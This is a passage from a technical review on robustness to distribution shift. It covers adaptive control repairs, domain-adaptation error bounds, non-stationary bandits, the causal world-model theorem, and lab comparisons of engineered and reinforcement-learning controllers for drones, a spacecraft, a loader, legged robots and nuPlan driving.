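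| Leakage | dk/dt = γx² − 0.01k | 5.3 | 7.6: unstable |
| Bound on the gain | k may not exceed 6 | 6 | 6 |

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. The gain stops rising at about a + d/w, where w is the width of the dead zone. A width of 0.1 is enough at a = 1 but not at a = 4. Widening it to 0.4 protects both plants, but the controller then allows errors four times as large, and it would fail again at a = 4 if the disturbance were twice as strong.

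Leakage pulls the gain steadily back towards zero. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains the drift as wind-up, in which a controller keeps adding up an error it can't remove, and describes corrections to the adaptive rule that counteract it. But leakage does harm when there is no disturbance. In the reactor (with an ideal actuator and a = 1), leakage would reduce the gain to 1, and the error would settle at 0.1 instead of zero.

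Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, give a stronger result for a dead zone combined with a correction that grows faster than the error. For a plant like the reactor, they prove that the error eventually falls to a level the designer has chosen, for any bounded disturbance, even if the designer doesn't know the value of a. But their plant has no actuator lag, so the proof doesn't cover the failure at 16.2. The 2021 review calls unmodelled dynamics a considerably harder problem than bounded disturbances or parameters that vary over time.

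Bounding the gain is the most direct way to deal with unmodelled dynamics. Hussain and colleagues prove that with such a bound every signal stays finite for any command, for a class of plants that includes the Rohrs counterexample. One condition is that the loop would be stable for every value of *a* in the assumed range if the gain were fixed at its bound, so the theorem applies only where a robust fixed design already exists. Adaptation can improve performance within that range, and *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), a doctoral thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives conditions under which it does. The advantage appears when the unmodelled dynamics have little effect, because the controller can then learn the uncertain parameters and track its target more closely.

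The remaining repair, persistent excitation, changes the signals instead of the rule. Suppose k is 6 and the reactor has settled at x = 0.2. The cooling is then −1.2, and the model reduces to 0.2a + d = 1.2. Both a = 1 with d = 1 and a = 4 with d = 0.4 satisfy this equation, so the controller can't determine a and d while the temperature stays constant, however long it runs. If the engineer deliberately varies the temperature, each new value gives another equation, and two equations are enough to find a and d. The drawback is that this disturbs the plant. Rohrs and colleagues warn that the test signal must be strong enough, at low enough frequencies, to outweigh the disturbances.

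Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the Rohrs paper, blamed much of the strange behaviour on poor excitation, because a constant command provides too little information to determine two unknown gains. He suggested following the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data" by monitoring the signals and switching adaptation off when they aren't informative enough.

All four repairs require some of the knowledge that adaptation seemed to make unnecessary. The engineer needs to know the size of the disturbances to set the dead zone, and the range of *a* and something about the lags to bound the gain. An adaptive controller can also search for the upper limit on the gain itself, as the X-15's did by waiting for an oscillation, but this works only if it interprets the oscillation correctly.

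### How far a frozen classifier can be trusted after a shift

The adaptive controllers above adjust one or two numbers. Learned systems usually have many more, and for them theorists ask a more statistical question: how much worse can a rule get when the data change? The best-known answer is for classifiers, which sort inputs into two categories. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that developers trained on the email of existing users and then gave to a new one. Their bound is

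new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/p))/m] + λ

| Term | Meaning | Measurable without labels from the new user? |
|---|---|---|
| Old error | How often the filter is wrong on the existing users' email | Yes |
| ½D | How much the rate at which two possible filters disagree can differ between old and new email | Yes, from unlabelled email |
| Square-root term | Allowance for estimating D from only m messages of each kind | Yes, it follows from v, m and p |
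| λ | The old and new errors added together, for the one filter that makes this sum smallest | No |

Here v is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set of possible filters is, and p is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. To estimate D, developers can train a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, D is small.

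As an example with invented numbers, suppose the old error is 5%, ½D is 8% and λ is 4%. With v = 10, p = 5% and 100,000 messages of each kind, the square-root term is about 20%. The guaranteed upper limit on the new user's error is then 37%, or about 24% with a million messages of each kind. The real error may be far lower. For a network with a v in the millions, the formula gives an uninformative limit above 100%, even with a million messages.

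The bound is more useful for showing which changes are dangerous. If the new user gets more email about sport, the inputs have changed but the right answers haven't. D rises, which developers can detect, and λ may stay small. If instead the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else marks as spam, D can be zero while λ is large. A filter that was perfect for the old users will then misclassify every newsletter. Unlabelled email can't reveal this problem, so developers need labels from the new user.

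The bound also holds for every filter in the set, whether someone wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. Only one of its four terms, the old error, can differ between the two.

Ben-David and colleagues then consider a new user who has labelled a few messages. The developers can retrain the filter to minimise a weighted error, with weight α on the new messages and 1 − α on the old ones. The gap between this weighted error and the error on the new user's email is at most (1 − α)(½D + λ). With the invented numbers, the gap is at most 12 percentage points if the filter learns only from old email and 3 points if α is 0.75. But a high α makes the filter rely more on a few messages, so chance has more influence. The best α depends on the amount of old and new data and how much the two differ. In their tests on classifying opinions in text, an intermediate α did better than using only old data, using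 only new data or counting every example equally.

### Learning while the rewards keep changing

A continual learner faces this choice between old and new data repeatedly. Theorists study it with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner picks one of several options, called arms, in each round and sees only that arm's reward. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with picking the best arm in every round.

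Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allow the average rewards to change as often as they like, but limit the total change. In each round, take the largest change in any arm's average reward, and add these up over all T rounds. The sum may not exceed a budget V. The change can come gradually or in sudden jumps, and it can be spread evenly or concentrated in the first third of the rounds. For their near-optimal method, the worst-case regret, as *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) reports it, is of the order of

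V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

With T = 10,000 and V = 10, this comes to about 1,000, up to constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is an average loss of 0.1 per round. In an unchanging environment, regret grows only as √T, or about 100 here.

The rate follows from a rough argument. Suppose the learner uses only the last W rounds. It then can't separate arms that differ by less than about 1/√W, which can add as much as T/√W to its regret. Changes inside the window make some of its data outdated, which can add as much as about V × W. With W = 100, each source of regret can add 1,000. With W = 10, noise alone can add over 3,000, and with W = 1,000, outdated data can add 10,000. Balancing the two gives a W of about (T/V)^(2/3) and the regret above.

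A learner has to discount old data because an average over its whole history responds slowly to change. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.9 for 5,000 rounds and 0.1 after that, while arm B always gives 0.5. A learner that averages all its data on A would need another 5,000 rounds before the average fell to 0.5. Over those rounds it would earn 2,000 less than if it had switched to B, the same loss as a frozen policy that always picks A. If it averaged only the last 100 rounds, the average would fall to 0.5 after 50. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* describes a standard algorithm that uses such a sliding window.

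Reinforcement learning has the same problem in a less obvious form. In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Parker and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so the incentive to explore shrinks as tries accumulate. Each new observation also gets less weight. In a task that lasts ten steps, the thousandth observation of an action contributes only about 1% of the updated estimate of that action's value. A robot that has learned which of two routes is less slippery may therefore keep taking that route long after the weather changes.

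They address this by dividing the bonus by an estimate of how likely the latest outcome was, so that surprising outcomes lead the algorithm to explore again. They prove a smaller upper bound on regret than for the original algorithm, but only for an ideal version with a perfect estimate. The formal proof covers a single shift, although they say it extends to several. A real detector makes errors, and the bound depends on them.

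No learner can cope with change that is too fast. Suppose that every 100 rounds a coin toss decides which of two arms has an average reward of 0.55 and which has 0.45. The total change over 10,000 rounds is at most 10. If the learner tries each arm 50 times and the rewards are 0 or 1, chance alone produces differences of about 0.1, which is as large as the real difference. By the time the learner has good evidence, the next toss is due. Always picking the same arm yields about 500 less on average than always picking the better one. A learner may do better, but only slightly.

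If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret given by the formula, and the loss per round never shrinks. In the extreme case where the coin decides every round, the past contains no information about the future and every policy does equally well on average.

Judging by these two examples, learning helps after a large and lasting change, like the collapse of arm A, but gains little when there are many small reversals. The rate is a worst case over every pattern of change within the budget, and real patterns may be much easier. For example, if the arms swapped every 100 rounds, a programmer who knew this could write a rule with no regret.

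The learner also has to check on arms it isn't using, because one of them may have improved. These checks serve the same purpose as disturbing a plant on purpose in adaptive control. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that they are needed even when rewards have little or no noise, since a perfect measurement of one arm gives no information about another. The paper also shows that, without noise, a single policy that tries to match the best results for every possible budget V must have a loss that grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4), where A is the number of arms. Knowing roughly how fast an environment changes therefore helps a learner, just as knowing the range of *a* helps an engineer.

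### What an agent must know to be robust

A learner can avoid much of this trial and error if it can predict the consequences of a change. It can do this with a causal model, which describes which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, and so can be used to predict what happens when somebody interferes with one of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

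The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent decides each night whether to preheat an office. It scores 1 if it heats and people come, or if it doesn't heat and nobody comes, and 0 otherwise, so it should heat if the chance that people come is above one half. The owner then tells the agent that the office will be closed with probability q. If people normally come with probability 0.8, the chance falls to 0.8(1 − q), which is one half at q = 0.375. Anyone who sees the agent stop heating at that point can calculate the 0.8.

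If the agent is allowed a regret of 0.05, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41. An observer could then conclude only that the probability lies between about 0.76 and 0.84, so a nearly optimal agent reveals only an approximate model.

An observer can identify causes in a similar way. A full car park usually means a full office, so an agent that heats the office whenever the car park is full will do well until visitors to a street festival park there. To be robust to this shift as well, the agent has to treat the visitors' cars differently from the employees' cars. An observer can then compare the agent's choices when something interferes with the car park and when something interferes with, for example, the train service, to find out which of these affects attendance.

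The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent has to do well under every shift in a very large set, which includes interference with any relevant variable and random mixtures of such interference.
- It receives a description of the shift, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem of noticing one.
- No single policy may be best under all shifts, since there would then be nothing to learn.
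- The agent's action may affect its score but not the variables that the score depends on. Preheating doesn't change who comes to work, so the office qualifies. The reactor doesn't, because cooling changes the temperature.

"Learned a causal model" here means only that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's behaviour under many shifts. The agent may not store the model in a recognisable form or use it well. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that are robust only to a narrow set of shifts. The fixed gain of 5 tolerates any a below 5 without containing a model of the reactor, because it only has to keep the loop stable, not achieve near-best performance.

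Later work has examined the restriction on actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps, where actions do change the environment. It also shows that an agent that considers only the immediate result of each action can be optimal without having learned how its actions change the environment. The paper suggests that different abilities, such as handling new tasks or new environments, may require different amounts of causal knowledge. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to robust decisions under uncertainty.

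### Engineered against learned systems

These results depend on whether a policy stays fixed or changes during use, and on what it can observe, not on whether people or data produced it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues covers handwritten filters, and the causal theorem covers any agent, including one that an engineer programmed.

Some theoretical limits apply to both expert-designed and learned systems. No constant gain will stabilise the reactor at a = 5, whether an engineer or an RL algorithm proposes it. Similarly, a monitor cannot detect from unlabelled email alone that a user's idea of spam has changed. Any claim that a system can cope with every change is therefore false.

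Theory can't predict which approach will do better in a particular building, aircraft or market. That depends on quantities that the theorems take as given, such as the range of a, the size of λ and the budget V, which people rarely know before the change has happened. Most of the guarantees are also for the worst case and leave out the cost of labour, data and failed trials. Either a learned or an engineered system could beat the other in nearly every real environment despite having a weaker worst-case guarantee.

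For the reactor, the fixed gain of 5 is simple and safe if somebody has measured the lags. If nobody has, the engineer may well pick 3 or 20, and an adaptive rule with a cautious bound may be the better choice. Experiments are needed to find out how often engineers know enough about their plants and how often learned systems have seen enough variety in training.

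## Laboratory comparisons of engineered and learned robot controllers

Robots suit such experiments well, because researchers can run two controllers on the same machine, change one condition and count the failures. In nearly all of the tests below, the learned policies stay frozen after training. Most of the engineered controllers use MPC, so they measure and replan many times a second, but the models they plan with usually stay fixed too. The exception is an older experiment with a pendulum, which also included versions that could adapt. (A later section covers controllers that estimate a change while they run.)

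### A racing drone that differs from its model

The most thorough of these comparisons is Song, Romero and colleagues' *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), which tested three controllers on a four-rotor drone that had to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. At racing speed the drone has little thrust to spare and little room for error, so a flaw in a controller's model soon causes a crash.

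Two of the controllers were hand-engineered. In trajectory tracking, a program takes hours to calculate the fastest flight that the model allows, including where the drone should be at each moment. Model predictive control (MPC) then keeps the drone on this schedule during the flight. Contouring control also uses MPC to follow a planned path, but without a schedule. It balances progress along the path against distance from it.

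The third controller was an RL policy, a small neural network that learned to fly within minutes in a simulator. At each step it received

reward = old distance to the gate − new distance to the gate − 0.01 × rotation rate

For example, a drone that gets 0.3 metres closer to the next gate while rotating at 5 radians per second earns 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 points. A collision subtracts 10 points, and finishing adds 10.

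The researchers designed or trained all three controllers with the same nominal model, which treats the drone as a simple rigid body. They tested the controllers on that model, on a more realistic simulator that includes airflow around the rotor blades, and on a real drone. In the simulators, each controller started from 50 random positions. The table shows each controller's success rate, with average lap time in brackets.

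| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

The test on the nominal model was harder than its name suggests, which helps explain why a controller built for that model succeeded only 44% of the time. Song and colleagues added a 40-millisecond delay and randomly varied the drone's thrust and drag to imitate a sagging battery and unknown air resistance. They had also trained the RL policy with a delay and random changes in thrust and drag, so its training covered much of this test, while the engineered controllers planned as if the model were exact.

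Trajectory tracking degraded most because the fastest possible flight uses all available thrust. If the real drone is slightly weaker than the model, it falls behind schedule and has no spare thrust to catch up. The real drone crashed immediately after launch.

The engineered controllers could fly this track reliably at lower speeds. In earlier work, engineers planned the trajectory with less thrust than the drone could deliver, and trajectory tracking completed every flight at 6.12 seconds a lap. Some of the same engineers also tuned contouring control by hand at the track and got robust laps of 5.8 seconds. Compared with these results, RL's lap times on the real drone were about 8–13% shorter, a much less dramatic advantage than 85% against 0%. RL was also less reliable than the slowed trajectory tracking.

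However, slowing down or retuning did not always help. Song and colleagues also built a more powerful drone, with a maximum thrust of 12 times its weight. An expert spent a long time at the track tuning contouring control for it, but the controller still couldn't get the drone through all the gates on the fastest path. The RL policy completed all 15 of its laps. On one flight, an old battery lost a lot of voltage, which slowed the drone but didn't make it crash.

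### Whether the optimizer or the objective made the difference

RL may have produced these results because it is better at solving the same problem or because it had a better problem to solve. Song and colleagues tested these explanations separately by changing the method and the problem one at a time.

RL was first trained on the engineers' objective of following the fastest trajectory, with the same penalties for straying from it as in MPC. It followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did in both simulators. Both controllers flew laps of about 4.9 seconds in the nominal simulator and failed in the realistic one, so learning a policy by trial and error did not by itself protect RL from the change in conditions.

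The next experiment used the same RL algorithm to train one policy to follow the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates, without randomizing thrust or drag. The trajectory-following policy failed on the realistic model. The gate-progress policy passed all the gates and kept its lap times low. It also flew closer to the middle of each gate, which left more room for error.

The objective affects how a controller responds to delays. If drag that the model leaves out makes a drone flying at 20 metres per second 0.1 seconds late, the drone is 2 metres behind its timetable. A tracking controller treats this gap as an error and tries to remove it, perhaps by cutting a corner and hitting the frame of a gate. With the gate objective, the delay no longer matters, because the best action depends on where the drone and the next gates are, not on where the drone should have been.

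Contouring control, which keeps the path but drops the timetable, did better than trajectory tracking in all three tests, so engineers can get part of the benefit without learning. The experiment did not test an engineered optimizer with the gate objective. Song and colleagues argue that classical optimal control can't handle this objective because it isn't convex (a program that improves a solution step by step can get stuck). If they are right, RL's advantage is that it lets people specify what they actually want.

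Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover other machines and other kinds of change, and in these RL doesn't always come out ahead.

### What varied training adds

Song and colleagues partly attribute the racing policy's robustness to domain randomization. The reactor from the previous section illustrates the method. With the lags in its cooling system, the gain has to lie between 1 and 16.2 if *a* is 1, and between 4 and 7.2 if *a* is 4. Suppose a program searches for a gain by trial and error in a simulator where *a* is always 1. Higher gains leave smaller errors, so the program might settle on 12, which would make a reactor with *a* = 4 unstable. If the simulator instead draws a new value of *a* between 1 and 4 for each trial, a gain of 12 fails in more than half of the trials, and only gains between 4 and 7.2 keep the reactor stable in all of them. The program then finds a robust gain without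 anyone calculating the limits, but someone still has to choose the range of *a*.

It is hard to say how much randomization contributed in drone racing. In the test of objectives, the policy that passed every gate on the realistic model had trained without randomization, so it wasn't essential there. For the real flights, Song and colleagues also measured the drone carefully, simulated its delay and left the fastest corrections to a separate low-level controller, and any of these may have mattered as much as randomization.

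Better evidence comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026), which used a simulated spacecraft to test policies trained with and without randomization. The spacecraft descends from 93 km to 10 km and slows from about 7,400 to 150 metres per second. Like the X-15, it needs different gains at different heights. Engineers calculated PID gains for 21 points along the expected flight, and the engineered controller interpolates between them using its estimates of speed and air pressure.

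The researchers compared this baseline with an RL policy that moved the flaps and fired the thrusters directly. They also built two hybrids. In one, the RL policy added its own commands to those of the PID controller. In the other, it could only scale the PID gains, to between half and double their normal values.

At first they trained the policies on a spacecraft with its normal mass, flaps and starting attitude (the direction in which it points). The best RL policies did better than the baseline under these conditions. When the conditions changed, the ranking depended on which one:

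- Rotating the spacecraft's distribution of mass, so that it turned differently from what the controllers assumed, hurt the RL policies more than the baseline.
- A different starting attitude hurt them much more. Even small differences could make the RL policies unstable, while the hybrid that only scaled the gains was almost as reliable as the baseline.
- Slower flaps hurt the baseline more. Its performance fell sharply once the flaps' bandwidth, a measure of how fast they respond, dropped below 14 radians per second (the normal value is 30).

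Fabisch and colleagues suspect that the random actions taken during RL training happened to prepare the controller for sluggish flaps. The training did not prepare it for a new starting attitude, because every run began with the same one.

The researchers then trained new policies while varying the starting attitude, mass (by up to 20% either way), mass distribution and flap speed. The table compares the controllers on 100 random combinations of mass, mass distribution and flap speed. The ranges cover three training runs for each type of learned controller. The errors are in the angle of attack, the angle in the vertical plane between the spacecraft's nose and its direction of flight.

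| | Engineered baseline | Hybrid that adds commands | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights completed | 79% | 93–94% | 98–100% |
| Median error | 0.05° | 0.05–0.07° | 0.10–0.12° |
| Error exceeded 2% of the time | 2.96° | 0.59–0.83° | 0.80–0.86° |

Reinforcement learning alone was usually about half as accurate as the baseline, but it avoided the rare large errors. Robust designs usually give up some accuracy to avoid such errors. The learned controllers also used the thrusters and flaps more.

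These results strongly suggest that varied training caused the improvement, because the same learning algorithm had been fragile without it. The comparison with the baseline is less fair, since engineers had calculated its gains for the normal spacecraft on its normal path, whereas the policies trained on a whole family of spacecraft. Given the same ranges, an engineer might have chosen more cautious gains and completed more than 79% of the flights. However, RL also succeeded in some conditions outside its training range. The researchers trained it with flap bandwidths of only 25–30 radians per second, because slower flaps made some of the training tasks much harder, but the tests went down to 12.

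Fabisch and colleagues prefer the hybrid that adds commands, even though RL alone completed more flights. Engineers can verify the PID part by formal analysis, and a monitor could switch off the learned part when the spacecraft leaves the tested range. The hybrid would then do no worse than the baseline outside that range, as long as the monitor detects the departure in time.

### Uneven ground

A change can also come from a machine's surroundings. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, trained RL policies to balance a real five-tonne construction loader on its two front wheels, and compared them with an MPC controller. The policies were trained on simulated flat ground and had no terrain sensor, but the balancing policy still drove the loader forwards and backwards over bumps 75 cm high. With MPC, the loader stayed upright but couldn't get over the first bump,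 even when the researchers raised the target speed.

The two controllers performed much more similarly on flat ground. Both kept the loader balanced while it stood still, spun on the spot or moved its arm. RL could follow target wheel speeds of up to 4 radians per second, the highest it was trained on, while MPC could reach 3.5.

Lorentz and colleagues attribute RL's success on the bumps to domain randomization. In each training run they changed the position of the arm, the centre of mass and the loader's resistance to turning, and pushed the simulated machine at random. Their explanation is plausible, because a slope affects a balancing machine somewhat as a push does. They also report that policies trained without simulated sensor noise were unreliable on the real loader. This supports varied training in general but doesn't show that it was what got the loader over the bumps.

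The MPC controller also used a cruder model, which treated the loader as a pendulum moving in a single plane and its hydraulic drive as a simple lag. The simulator for RL predicted the drive's behaviour with a neural network trained on nearly two hours of data from the real machine. Some of RL's advantage may therefore have come from a more accurate model of the hydraulics. An MPC controller could in principle use such a model too, though it would need more computing while the loader is driving.

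The loader tests also provide a rare measurement of how a learned policy performs just outside its training range. The policy that tips the loader up onto two wheels can't observe the angle of the arm, which varied between 29° and 31° in training. On the real machine, the manoeuvre worked in all 11 attempts at 28°, 1° below that range, and in all 12 at 31°. It became unreliable at 34°, 3° above the range, where it worked in 11 of 14 attempts. In the three failures, the loader tipped too far and its bucket touched the ground. Lorentz and colleagues explain that a raised arm makes the machine harder to slow down.

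Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, compared RL and MPC on a simulated 12 kg four-legged robot. They trained the RL policy only to walk in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second on flat ground with good grip. The robot covered less distance in the same time under this policy on a slippery surface, and even less on uneven ground.

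Akki and Chen contrast RL's trouble on new terrain with MPC's ability to recover, but their terrain results are for RL only. Those results show that a narrowly trained policy performs worse on unfamiliar ground, and leave open whether MPC would have declined less. Akki and Chen compared the two controllers directly on pushes, and the table gives the strongest push each one withstood.

| Direction of the push | RL | MPC |
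|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 520 N | 260 N |
| Backwards | 950 N | 330 N |
| To one side | 210 N | 290 N |
| To the other side | 250 N | 340 N |

In simulation, the RL policy withstood a backward push of about eight times the robot's weight, which is about 118 newtons. It had learned to walk mainly with the knee joints, which help against pushes along the direction of travel but not against sideways ones. MPC spread the work over all three joints of each leg. If the robot's body hit the ground, MPC could get it walking again, while the RL policy had difficulty doing so. Which controller handles disturbances better therefore depends on the direction of the push and whether the robot is allowed to fall. The RL policy also used about 40% less energy than MPC to cover the same distance.

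The loader's policy and the walking robot's policy were both trained on flat ground, but the loader's training included random pushes and changes to the machine. Akki and Chen suggest domain randomization as a next step. The contrast between the two studies is consistent with the idea that breadth of training matters, but it can't confirm it because a two-wheeled loader and a four-legged robot differ in many other ways.

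### New caves

In *Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025), a simulated four-rotor drone has to fly to a target in a cave without hitting anything. Ward and colleagues trained and tuned their controllers in one cave, then tested them on the same drone in another. They did this for a pair of small artificial caves and a pair of large ones based on scans of real tunnels.

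The engineered controller searches a map of the cave for a route, plans a smooth trajectory along it and uses feedback to follow that trajectory. The second controller uses a form of model predictive control (MPC). At every step, it simulates 1,024 random command sequences and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. The third, which the researchers call learning-based, is a hybrid that uses the same MPC but replaces the purely random draws with sequences that a neural network proposes to suit the target and nearby walls. The fourth uses the learning-based controller in familiar surroundings and switches to the engineered one when a monitor classifies the situation as unlike those in training.

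| Success rate | Small caves: familiar → new | Large caves: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered planner | 100% → 94% | 93% → 86% |
| MPC with random draws | 98% → 93% | 90% → 78% |
| MPC with learned draws | 100% → 71% | 88% → 76% |
| Switching controller | 99% → 92% | 92% → 84% |

Ward and colleagues give different starting values for the large caves in their text and in their results table. In the text, the learned controller falls from 93% to 76% and the engineered one from 88% to 86%. The figures in the table above come from their results table and are probably right, because the researchers also write that the switching controller came within two points of the engineered one in the large caves, which is true only if the engineered one started at 93%.

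The MPC with random draws is a useful control because it differs from the learned version only in where its proposals come from. In the small caves it lost 5 points and the learned version lost 29, so the failure clearly came from the learned part. In the large caves both lost 12 points, so the learned part seems to have done no extra harm. Variety in training may explain the difference. The small training cave contained a single block, while the new one had 23 pillars. The large training cave was a network of tunnels with debris, and the new one included two similar tunnels. With only 100 flights per cave, the gap in the large caves between the learned controller's loss of 12 points and the engineered planner's loss of 7 could be due to chance.

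The engineered planner was reliable but slower. In the new large cave, its successful flights took 133 seconds on average, compared with 38 for the learned controller. The switching controller took 51 seconds and succeeded almost as often as the engineered planner, so the monitor largely worked as intended.

The planner had an advantage in this test that the engineered controllers in the drone race lacked. It received a map of each new cave as input and calculated a new route, and the drone behaved exactly as the model predicted. In the race, the gates stayed where they were, but the drone's behaviour changed and no longer matched the engineers' assumptions.

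### When the engineer's model stops being true

Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, had reinforcement learning (RL) and model predictive control (MPC) swing up a simulated pendulum on a moving cart and keep it balanced. They then added friction of varying strength to the pendulum's joint, which made MPC's original model less accurate, and tested frozen and adaptive versions of each method. The adaptive MPC estimated the friction while it ran, and the adaptive RL policy got 5% more training on the changed pendulum. MPC did better than RL if it could identify the friction and include it in its model. If it could not, it did worse than RL once its model was inaccurate enough.

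The newer studies suggest that the breadth of a learned policy's training matters in the same way. The next table groups their results by whether the engineered controller's model was still valid after the change and whether the learned policy's training had covered that change.

| Study | Change | Did the model still hold? | Did training cover the change? | Which coped better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
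| Song and colleagues | Real airflow and battery | No | Partly | RL |
| Fabisch and colleagues | New starting attitude | Yes | No | Engineered |
| Fabisch and colleagues | Rotated mass | No | No | Engineered |
| Fabisch and colleagues | Slow flaps | No | No | RL |
| Fabisch and colleagues | Mass and flaps together, after varied training | No | Mostly | RL |
| Lorentz and colleagues | Bumps | No | Only through random pushes | RL |
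| Ward and colleagues | New caves | Yes | No | Engineered |
| Akki and Chen | Pushes | Yes | Probably not | RL lengthways, MPC sideways |

The engineered controller did better in the new caves and from the new starting attitude, where its model was still accurate and the RL policy's training didn't help. The RL policy did better where the model was wrong and the training had covered at least part of the change. When the model was wrong and the training had not covered the change, either controller could do better, as in the tests with the rotated mass and the slow flaps.

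Under forward and backward pushes, the MPC controller withstood only about half or a third of the force that RL did, even though it planned with the same physics simulator that ran the test and so had a practically exact model. Its planner may have been too weak to make good use of that model. It chose the best of a set of sampled actions, which Akki and Chen describe as a simple method and one of several that the software offers.

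This pattern rests on only eight results, and nobody predicted it before the experiments. Still, it suggests asking, before choosing a controller, which of the engineer's assumptions the expected change would break and whether the simulator can reproduce that change.

### Baselines and tuning

The main weakness of these comparisons is the quality of the losing controller. Lorentz and colleagues describe their MPC controller as state-of-the-art in the body of the paper and as a simple baseline in the supplement. The second description seems more accurate. Their MPC couldn't tip the loader up or set it down gently, because its model left out the moments when wheels leave or touch the ground. Other groups have extended MPC to legged robots that constantly make and break contact, though the researchers point out that this required fixed step patterns or special planners.

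Most of these researchers also favoured one method. The Song and Lorentz teams both set out to show what RL could do, and their papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent. Ward and colleagues proposed the switching controller, which is worthwhile because the learned controller fails in new caves. Fabisch and colleagues based their case for varied training on the failures they found after ordinary training. These preferences don't make the measurements wrong, but people usually put more work into a method they believe in, and a few more weeks of work on the other controller might have changed several of these rankings.

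The human work behind each kind of controller is hard to count because it happens at different stages. With contouring control, an expert at the track adjusts the balance between speed and accuracy until the drone stops hitting gates. RL needs no tuning at the track, but somebody has to measure the drone, build the simulator, choose what to randomize and write the reward beforehand. For the loader, Lorentz and colleagues trained four separate policies with different rewards, made some penalties stricter as training progressed, and hand-wrote rules for switching between the policies. Akki and Chen used a program to search for good RL settings before the final training. If the machine changes later, an engineer may need an afternoon to retune a gain, while an RL team may need new measurements and a new simulator but only minutes of training.

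The spacecraft, the walking robot and the cave drone existed only in simulation. This can favour engineered controllers, which may then plan with the same equations that generate the test. It can also favour RL, which can fail millions of times in training without breaking anything. The racing drone and the loader were real, but the drone raced in a hall where 36 cameras measured its position almost perfectly. The experiment therefore didn't include the sensor changes that a drone relying on its own camera would face.

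Finally, most of the tests compare controllers at a single setting, although a cautious setting can make up for a poor model. A fairer experiment would run each controller at several speeds and plot success rate against lap time. Song and colleagues provide a few points for such a plot with the first real drone, on which RL completed 85% of its flights at 5.35 seconds a lap and trajectory tracking completed all of its flights at 6.12. A slightly slower RL policy might also have completed every flight and still beaten 6.12 seconds. That result would be stronger evidence for RL than the crashes of a controller at full thrust.

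## Benchmark comparisons in driving, Go and numerical optimization

A robot controller mostly corrects a machine's motion, whereas driving through traffic, playing Go and finding the lowest value of a function depend more on choosing between options. Researchers usually compare programs for these tasks on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test problems with fixed scoring rules. Most of the learned systems in these comparisons are frozen policies.

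### Predicting a driver and steering a car

nuPlan is a benchmark for planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next. It draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, cut into scenarios of 15 seconds. The simulator gives each planner a detailed map and the exact position and speed of everyone on the road, so sensor errors play no part.

In nuPlan's open-loop test, the recording plays back unchanged, and the planner predicts where the human driver will go over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner steers a simulated car. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does, or react to it according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

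dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is a vehicle's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the safety margin and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how early the vehicle reduces its acceleration as it nears its target speed. With invented values of a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, s* = 10 m and δ = 4, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 40 metres accelerates at 0.74 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 5 metres, the car brakes at 3.2 m/s².

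In the open-loop test, each prediction starts from where the human driver was, so errors don't carry over. In the closed-loop test, an error moves the car, and the next prediction starts from its new position. A planner that learned by imitating human drivers has seen few examples of a car half a metre out of its lane, so its next decision is likely to be worse and the car drifts further. The planner's errors have taken it outside its training range, even though the roads and traffic haven't changed. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan paper, neither augmented data nor closed-loop training fully solved this problem.

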